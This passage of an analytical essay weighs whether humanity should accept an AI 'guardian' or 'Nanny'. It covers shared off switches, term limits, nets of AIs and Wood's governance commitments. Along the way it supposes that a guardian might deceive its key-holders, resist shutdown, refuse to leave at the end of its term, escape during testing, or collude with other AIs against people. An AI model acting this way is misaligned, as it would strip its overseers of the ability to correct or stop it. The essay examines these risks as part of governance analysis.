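The citizens of the Culture sometimes wonder what they are for. Bostrom takes up that question in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which assumes that technology has solved nearly all practical problems and that the world is well governed. He distinguishes between shallow and deep redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines take people's jobs, but people can still find purpose in exercise, learning or raising children. In deep redundancy, these activities lose their practical point as well. A drug can keep people fit, a machine can put knowledge directly into their brains, and a robot may be better than they are at raising their children.

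Bostrom thinks much of value could survive even this. People could still feel great pleasure and have rich experiences of beauty or understanding. They could do things for their own sake, and set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. Culture or tradition might also give people goals that require their own efforts, such as a promise to a dead friend to do something in person, which a robot couldn't do for them.

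Bostrom's book is therefore a weaker objection to a guardian than it may seem. Technology would cause the loss of purpose, and people in a world of abundance would face it with or without an AI in charge. The guardian would take away one further purpose, keeping humanity safe. That work is serious and absorbing for the few people who do it, but most would be glad if it were no longer necessary.

### Losing control without a ruler

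The critics usually compare life under a guardian with self-government, but people might lose self-government even without a guardian. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose nearly all their influence without any AI seizing power. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions need people less. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies may be as unresponsive to its citizens as some oil-rich states are to theirs.

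These changes would reinforce one another. Companies with more money and fewer workers could lobby for laws that suit them, and citizens whose labour nobody needed could not resist by going on strike. Even if each decision to replace a person with a cheaper and better machine were reasonable, people could end up unable to change course. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent, but they describe this as a risk rather than a prediction, since voters may act while they still have influence.

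If they are right, refusing a guardian would not by itself keep humans in control. A benevolent guardian might even be better than this drift, because it would at least be trying to look after people. Pettit's theory is less help here, since no single agent would be dominating anyone. He does allow people to complain to a bystander who could put things right, and here the bystanders would be the governments that still had the power to intervene. A guardian could also be the last stage of the drift, if people who had grown used to leaving every decision to machines also let them decide whether to have a guardian.

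### What are safety and welfare worth?

These losses are easy to overstate. About 60 million people die every year, most of them from disease, and death ends their liberty too. Hundreds of millions already live under governments that they can't remove and that don't care about them. For them, a guardian that was certainly good would be an enormous improvement. Someone may prefer governing himself to being safe, but rejecting the guardian for that reason would also impose his choice on others, such as the parents of a child with leukaemia.

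The argument from welfare is a weaker case for a guardian than it seems, however, because an AI that could cure leukaemia could give doctors the cure without ruling anyone. Only preventing attacks requires power over people who do not want to cooperate, so the case for a guardian depends almost entirely on safety.

The earlier comparison between the chance that a guardian is good and the chance of surviving 200 years without one can also include what people lose under a good guardian. Suppose the guardian is certain to be good but reduces the value of life by a fraction c, leaving 1 − c. It is worth having if c is less than 1 − S, where S is the chance of surviving without it. With an assumed yearly risk of 1%, S is 13%, so people should accept the guardian unless it removes more than 87% of life's value. At 0.1% a year, the limit is 18%. If vaccines, treaties and better laboratory security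 could reduce the risk to 0.01% a year, the limit would be only 2%, and even a perfect guardian might not be worth the loss of self-government.

Kant would reject the calculation, because he did not think a ruler could justify taking away people's rights by making them happy. But he also thought a state must survive to protect anyone's rights, so he could hardly ignore a high risk of extinction.

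The calculation also assumes that the losses last as long as the benefits. If people have another 10,000 years ahead of them, the 200 years under the guardian are only 2% of that time. If the guardian halved the value of life and then left, people would lose 1% of the total value, though the whole loss would fall on the eight generations who lived under it. If it never left, they would lose half. So a strict guardian that gave up power could be much better for people overall than a gentle one that stayed, provided they were safe without it by then.

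## Can a guardian be answerable and still protect?

People would lose much less to a guardian that left on time than to one that stayed, but somebody has to be able to make it leave. Any way of doing that is also a weakness, because a terrorist could rig a vote, steal a password or capture a switch. If nothing can stop the guardian, a terrorist can't stop it, but neither can anyone who discovers that it is doing harm, so its builders would have to get everything right before they started it.

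### Sharing the off switch

An off switch can be designed to be hard for a few attackers to use but easy for a larger number of honest people. Suppose nine people in different countries each hold a key to the guardian's off switch. Attackers have a 10% chance of bribing or threatening any one of them into using their key. If the guardian develops a serious fault, each key-holder has an 80% chance of recognising it and using their key. These figures are assumptions, and the example also assumes that what each key-holder does is independent of what the others do.

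| Keys needed to stop the guardian | Chance that attackers can stop it | Chance that honest key-holders stop a faulty guardian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 98% |
| 9 | One in a billion | 13% |

If nine people each hold a key to stop the guardian and one key is enough, attackers will probably succeed in stopping it. If all nine keys are required, the keyholders will usually fail to stop a faulty guardian. Requiring five keys works well in both cases, so the trade-off between answerability and protection can be much milder than it first seems.

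But this result depends heavily on the key-holders judging independently. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the guardian, which supplies most of the key-holders' information, deceives all nine at once. The chance of stopping a faulty guardian then falls from 98% to about 78%, and even a thousand key-holders could not raise it above 80%. Attackers who took over the machinery that counts the keys would not need to bribe anyone. The switch also has to work even if the guardian resists being stopped.

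Stopping the guardian would itself be dangerous, because it would give a chance to anyone waiting to attack. Human police and inspectors would have to be ready to take over, so people would have to keep paying and training them while the guardian did their jobs.

A veto over individual decisions would be less drastic, but it could be too slow. Bostrom warned that a dangerous discovery might come with only hours or days of notice. As a compromise, the guardian could take reversible measures at once but need permission to continue them. For example, it could seal a laboratory for two days, but would have to persuade a court to keep it closed longer. This would fail if stopping a threat required something irreversible, such as destroying the only samples of a virus or killing the person about to release it. The court might also start to approve requests out of habit, especially if the guardian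 had been right many times before and the judges could not understand its evidence.

### Keeping the guardian weak

Another approach is to build a guardian that people can control because it is not very clever. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, explain why a guardian has to reach beyond its own laboratory at all. A "local" solution makes one AI safe, but it does nothing about a dangerous AI that somebody else builds. They sort the "global" solutions, which would deal with every AI on Earth, into four groups:

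- No AI: people ban advanced AI or otherwise prevent it.
- One AI: the first superintelligent AI prevents the creation of any others.
- A net of AIs: many AIs police one another, so that no single one can take over.
- Humans inside AI: people become part of the system, for example through brain implants.

Turchin and colleagues place the AI Nanny in the one-AI group and describe four levels of it. The simplest is a surveillance system with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. A more capable version would come from a large international project and rely on extensive knowledge of the world rather than quick thinking. Another would be a police force of many narrow AIs. Goertzel's design is the most intelligent of the four, and they accept his critics' point that it would be as hard to control as any other powerful AI. They think a weaker system might offer a "Goldilocks'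 path" between its ability to control research and people's ability to control it.

A guardian can be answerable and still protect people only if it is clever enough to stop attackers but not too clever for its supervisors to oversee. That could become impossible as attackers improve. A simple program can screen synthetic DNA orders for known pathogens, but it will miss new ones that criminals design with AI. People would then have to make the guardian cleverer or accept that it no longer protects them. Better methods of supervision would let them oversee a cleverer guardian, so a lot depends on whether supervisors or attackers improve faster.

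Turchin and colleagues suggest building a Nanny out of many opaque neural networks, so that it could not easily improve itself, and making it too large to escape over the internet. The size seems harmless, but the opacity would do more harm than good, because inspectors who could not understand the guardian would have little chance of noticing a hidden loyalty or a misunderstood goal.

People could also limit the guardian's job rather than its intelligence. A guardian that only policed dangerous technology would have no authority to run houses or end scarcity. But it would need to interpret its job, and the boundaries are vague because explosives depend on chemistry, chemistry depends on education, and almost everything depends on electricity. Courts keep human officials within their powers because the officials obey court rulings. Courts could restrain a guardian in the same way only if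 it were weak enough or well-meaning enough to obey.

### Making it temporary

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes that major new laws and institutions lapse after a stated period, such as 20 years, unless people vote to renew them. This is one of many ideas in the essay, which says that nobody has examined them deeply and that some may prove harmful. Thomas Jefferson supported a similar idea, telling James Madison that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years because "the earth belongs always to the living generation".

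The precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members started with interim agreements. After five years they began negotiating permanent ones, which came into force four years later. Forethought reports that the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. A guardian's founders would have similar difficulty persuading governments, but a government that would refuse a 200-year arrangement might agree to one lasting nine years.

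The essay also suggests measuring the term in "subjective" time, so that an arrangement ends after a set amount of computation. This would suit an AI that thinks much faster than people, since it might do centuries' worth of thinking before the first election.

Shorter terms could prevent many bad years. In the earlier illustration, the guardian has a 1% yearly chance of developing a serious fault, and people should expect about 114 bad years in a 200-year term if nobody can repair it. If they could inspect the guardian every 20 years and replace a faulty one, they should expect about 20. That is still ten times as many as if they could make repairs within a year.

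All this assumes that the guardian leaves when its term ends. Intelsat only ran satellites, so it had no way to force its members to keep the interim agreements. A guardian stronger than every government would step down only if its own goals led it to, so people would have no way to enforce the term. Goertzel's 200-year deadline has this weakness, and a 20-year deadline would have it too.

Even an obedient guardian might be hard to dismiss. If the dangerous technologies still existed when the vote came, and the human inspectors had all retired, a vote against renewal would leave people defenceless. They would probably renew the guardian every time, whatever they thought of it. To have a real choice, they would need a working alternative, which again means maintaining two systems of protection.

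### Several guardians and mutual transparency

In a net of AIs, some members could stop another from doing harm. Turchin and colleagues compare this to an immune system, which attacks a cancerous cell before it multiplies. Together the AIs would be more intelligent than any one that went wrong, and because their goals would differ, a mistake in one set of goals would not ruin everything. For this to work, the AIs would have to find cooperation worthwhile, have a peaceful way to settle disputes, and agree on a police force to stop any AI that tried to grow without limit.

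Having several guardians is an attractive answer to the trade-off between answerability and protection. A terrorist who disabled one guardian would still face the others, and the others could also remove a guardian that turned against people. Suppose there are three guardians, two must agree before any of them acts, and each has a 10% chance of being bad. If those chances are independent, the probability of a bad majority is only 2.8%. But if the same training methods give all three the same faults, they are either all good or all bad, and the probability is still 10%.

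The paper acknowledges that a net of AIs could fail. The AIs might go to war, or one might defeat the others and rule alone. A rogue AI could also act too quickly for the majority to respond, for instance by making a deadly virus in a single laboratory. Many AIs would require many projects, and the paper cites research by Bostrom and colleagues finding that more competing teams mean more risk, since some will be careless. Wood doubts that rival superintelligences would restrain one another at all, because each would fear an attack.

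The AIs might also keep peace among themselves at humanity's expense, much as two empires can avoid a war by dividing a third country between them. They would be answerable to one another, and people would benefit only if enough of the AIs cared about people. Enhancing humans or connecting them to machines might bring them into the system and give them a share of the power. But a more capable AI could then appear inside the system and no longer need its human members, so Turchin and colleagues think this arrangement would need its own AI police.

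A net can police itself only if its members can see what the others are doing. The paper draws on the science fiction writer David Brin's proposal for a transparent society, in which ordinary people can watch those who watch them. Such a guardian could look into every laboratory, but its own records would be open to the public. Even secrecy would be informative, as it was in 1939, when German scientists stopped publishing on uranium and their silence was a hint that they were working on a bomb.

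Mutual transparency would make abuse harder to hide, but people would still need the power to stop the abuse they saw. Some of the guardian's reasons would also have to stay secret, and if it showed where it was looking, attackers would know where it was not. So people would again have to rely on a few inspectors. Everyone would also lose a great deal of privacy, including people no one had reason to suspect.

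### Hughes and the licensing of superpowers

Techno-progressives would rather give a guardian's work to institutions that are, or could be made, answerable to the public. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, a talk at the Singularity Summit, Hughes (2007) joked about relying on "three guys in their shorts in some AI computer lab" to solve all the world's problems. He accepted that an AI as able as humans was likely and probably very dangerous, but he did not think making it friendly would be enough, because its motives could drift and it might learn to edit them.

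He proposed licensing "superpowers". People need a licence to drive a car, so he thought they should also need one to use an equally dangerous AI. Only governments may own nuclear weapons, so perhaps only governments should own superintelligences above a certain level. The most dangerous abilities, which he called the AI equivalents of bombs, would belong under accountable democratic control. He also thought a machine mind that could understand and obey the duties of a citizen should be subject to the law like everyone else and able to own property and vote, though a democracy would have to decide how many votes a mind that could copy itself should get.

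Hughes wanted to build on existing networks and agreements. Governments and security firms had networks for detecting computer viruses, which could also look for dangerous AI. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, about 40 countries had agreed to restrict trade in certain weapons, supercomputers and software. Hughes cited the Storm Worm as a warning that even a program far less intelligent than a human could make inspection difficult. It had reportedly infected up to two million computers by September 2007, and the infected machines attacked researchers who tried to examine it.

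He also saw that the trade-off would return, because an international police force strong enough to catch dangerous AIs would probably need powerful AI of its own. He asked how well a soldier can control an elephant on a battlefield. His main answer was to enhance human intelligence, which has the same difficulty as the "Goldilocks' path" because humans would have to improve as fast as the machines. He also thought that people might have to ban some technologies, and that delaying the Singularity might be better than dying in it.

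Hughes suggested licensing superintelligence as an idea for discussion, but he did not explain how voters would control a government that owned a superintelligence. Such a government might need fewer soldiers and officials, who are among the people best placed to disobey it. An international body, as an alternative to a guardian, might also need sweeping powers. Turchin and colleagues consider a United Nations agency for AI, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities, and conclude that it would need such tight and swift control that it would in effect be a world government.

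### Wood's design commitments

Wood has tried to specify what an acceptable arrangement would look like. In July 2026 he published *Design commitments for trustworthy technoprogressive governance* (dw2, 2026), a checklist for judging institutions, technologies and policies. It assumes that technology can transform human life and that societies need good institutions to benefit from it. Its commitments cover people's interests, the use of evidence, and the control of power.

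Wood derived them from his earlier essay, "Building a Spiral of Trust for Emerging Technologies". The spiral starts with institutions and tools that deserve limited trust. People give them enough legitimacy and influence to affect powerful organisations, then use them to scrutinise more powerful systems. People extend their trust where the evidence justifies it, and repeat the process. Wood wants this trust to be "warranted, bounded, contestable, and revisable".

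An auditor could, for example, begin by predicting which hospital computer systems would fail. If its predictions were accurate, people might let it inspect power stations, and later AI laboratories. If it did badly, they could turn to someone else. Launching an AI Nanny would mean trusting it almost without limit from the start, with no way to reverse the decision. The spiral might eventually lead to an AI with a good deal of authority, but people would grant that authority in steps they could reverse.

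This takes time, and a good record with hospitals is weak evidence about how an auditor would handle a superintelligence. Wood's commitments are more useful for testing particular designs. The table applies five of them to the AI Nanny.

| Commitment | What Wood asks for | What the AI Nanny offers |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability (C1) | Greater power must face more scrutiny, challenge and correction | It listens to critics but decides for itself whether they are right |
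| Irreversible power (C5) | An exceptionally high burden of proof | It takes control on the strength of tests made beforehand |
| Reversibility (C6) | Where uncertainty is high, a preference for measures people can monitor, correct, halt or reverse | Nobody can halt it before its deadline |
| Future choice (C11) | No premature lock-in of institutions, technologies or values | It leaves within 200 years, but hands over to another AI |
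| Diversity (C12) | Several institutions and technical designs, where feasible | One AI enforces one set of goals everywhere |

The Nanny clearly fails on accountability. *The vital foundation* (dw2, 2026), a rewrite Wood published in September, adds that people need ways to remove leaders who exceed or abuse their mandate, and the Nanny provides none. It also fails on diversity, because if it misunderstood a word such as "scarcity", it would make the same mistake in every country at once. Wood's example of this danger is the 2008 financial crisis, when hidden connections between banks let trouble spread through the whole system.

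Goertzel's proposal does a little better on future choice. It sets an end date, and a Nanny that prevented extinction would preserve choices that people would otherwise lose. But nobody could change the arrangement before then.

C5 permits irreversible power but puts the burden of proof on those who want it, and the Nanny's supporters could not yet meet it. In the earlier illustration of a villain skilful enough to pass every test, confidence in the guardian could never rise above about 94.7%, which is hardly exceptional proof when everyone's future is at stake. Wood also warns, under C9, that a misaligned AI might escape during testing, so the evidence of safety has to come from the design. That risk casts doubt on Goertzel's advice to observe how the Nanny behaves before giving it much power.

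Goertzel could reply that Wood's wording leaves a lot of room for a Nanny. Wood asks people to "prefer" reversible measures and to avoid "unnecessary" monopoly and "premature" lock-in, but if only a Nanny could prevent a catastrophe, its monopoly would be necessary. Wood also says that no system should gain irreversible authority "merely because" it is cleverer than humans, but Goertzel's reason for a Nanny is that humans are in danger. Wood admits that his commitments to human agency and to preventing catastrophes can conflict, and he recommends reviewing such conflicts with an open mind, which is sensible but does not settle them. In the September version, he also tells people to consider the harm inaction could do, which helps Goertzel if the danger is as great as he thinks.

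A redesigned Nanny could satisfy most of the list. It might police only a few dangerous technologies, for a 20-year term that would end unless a vote renewed it. Many people might hold its keys, and several separately built systems might have to agree. Human courts would review its actions. It would be slower and easier to sabotage than Goertzel's Nanny, and someone might die as a result.

People would also need to be able to use their controls under pressure. In a 2024 post on dw2, Wood recounts how Boeing fitted its 737 Max aircraft with software that pushed the nose down whenever it calculated that the plane was about to stall, whatever the pilots were doing. The pilots could switch it off if they acted quickly enough, but Boeing skipped the retraining to release the aircraft sooner. The sensors proved less reliable than the company expected, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346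 people. Key-holders who had never practised stopping a guardian might also fail to do so in time.

The largest gap in Wood's scheme is enforcement. He distinguishes between designing institutions that deserve trust and making them strong enough that powerful companies and states cannot opt out, and he treats the second task as an open problem. An institution that no state could opt out of would begin to look like a guardian. It would still differ from the AI Nanny if it depended on the continuing support of many governments and their staff, who could withdraw that support. But a few strong governments could then wreck the institution by withdrawing theirs.

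### Could agreement buy the same delay?

Goertzel wanted the Nanny mainly to give people time to learn how to build a superintelligence safely. They might get some of that time by agreeing to develop AI more slowly. Even a delay much shorter than 200 years could let them improve their tests or build better institutions.

The obvious difficulty is cheating. If the United States slowed down, China could speed up and overtake it, and the United States would have the same temptation. Forethought compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. Forethought is hopeful because the game would repeat. It expects each country's spies to notice if the other sped up, and thinks leaders who are already on top would not want to gamble on an economy that doubled every six months.

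A small example shows how repetition helps. Suppose that each year both countries gain 3 each if both go slowly and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single year, racing is better whatever the other country does. Now suppose there is always a chance d of another year, and that once one country has raced, both race from then on. Going slowly is worth an expected total of 3/(1 − d) to each country, and racing first is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Going slowly is at least as good when d is 50% or more.

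If cheating took two years to discover, the cheat would gain 5 twice, and d would have to be at least 71%. If a country could win a permanent lead before anyone noticed, the others could not punish it later, and the agreement would probably fail. Quick detection is therefore crucial. Chip factories and power stations are fairly easy to see, so governments could agree to limit how many they build each year. Better software is much harder to detect, and Forethought warns that software alone might produce huge advances.

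In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Dario Amodei called for developing the most advanced AI at a more careful pace. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside the companies. Evaluators in the right meetings could notice software progress speeding up, which a satellite would miss, so they might help with the hardest part of detection. But a company that admitted them voluntarily could limit what they saw or ask them to leave.

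The White House accord of 29 September 2026 was voluntary too. Wood's second commitment on power (C2) is to expect powerful organisations to resist accountability, even when the constraints are reasonable. On that view, voluntary promises are a useful start but a poor substitute for law, because a company is most likely to break them when it has most to gain. An American accord also has no authority over a laboratory in China.

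Pacing AI would protect people from fewer dangers than the Nanny would. Someone could still make a plague with existing technology, and evaluators embedded at an AI company would not find him. Slower progress in AI might, however, delay the discovery of easier methods. If a pacing agreement broke down, people would lose its protection but could negotiate another. They could not start again after a mistake with a guardian that nobody could remove.

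It would also help if fewer people wanted to hurry. In *Removing the pressure to rush*, a February 2026 post, Wood argues that some developers accept the risks of superintelligence because they see it as the only hope of curing ageing, which they blame for about 100,000 deaths a day. He proposes to show them another way by giving middle-aged mice eight treatments together that repair the damage of ageing, with the eventual aim of at least doubling the time the mice have left. An earlier trial of four treatments did not reach the target. Wood calls his argument a hypothesis. He also has an interest in it, because he is executive director of the foundation that runs the experiments and was asking for donations. He acknowledges that even if the experiments succeeded, companies would still want profits and governments would still fear their rivals.
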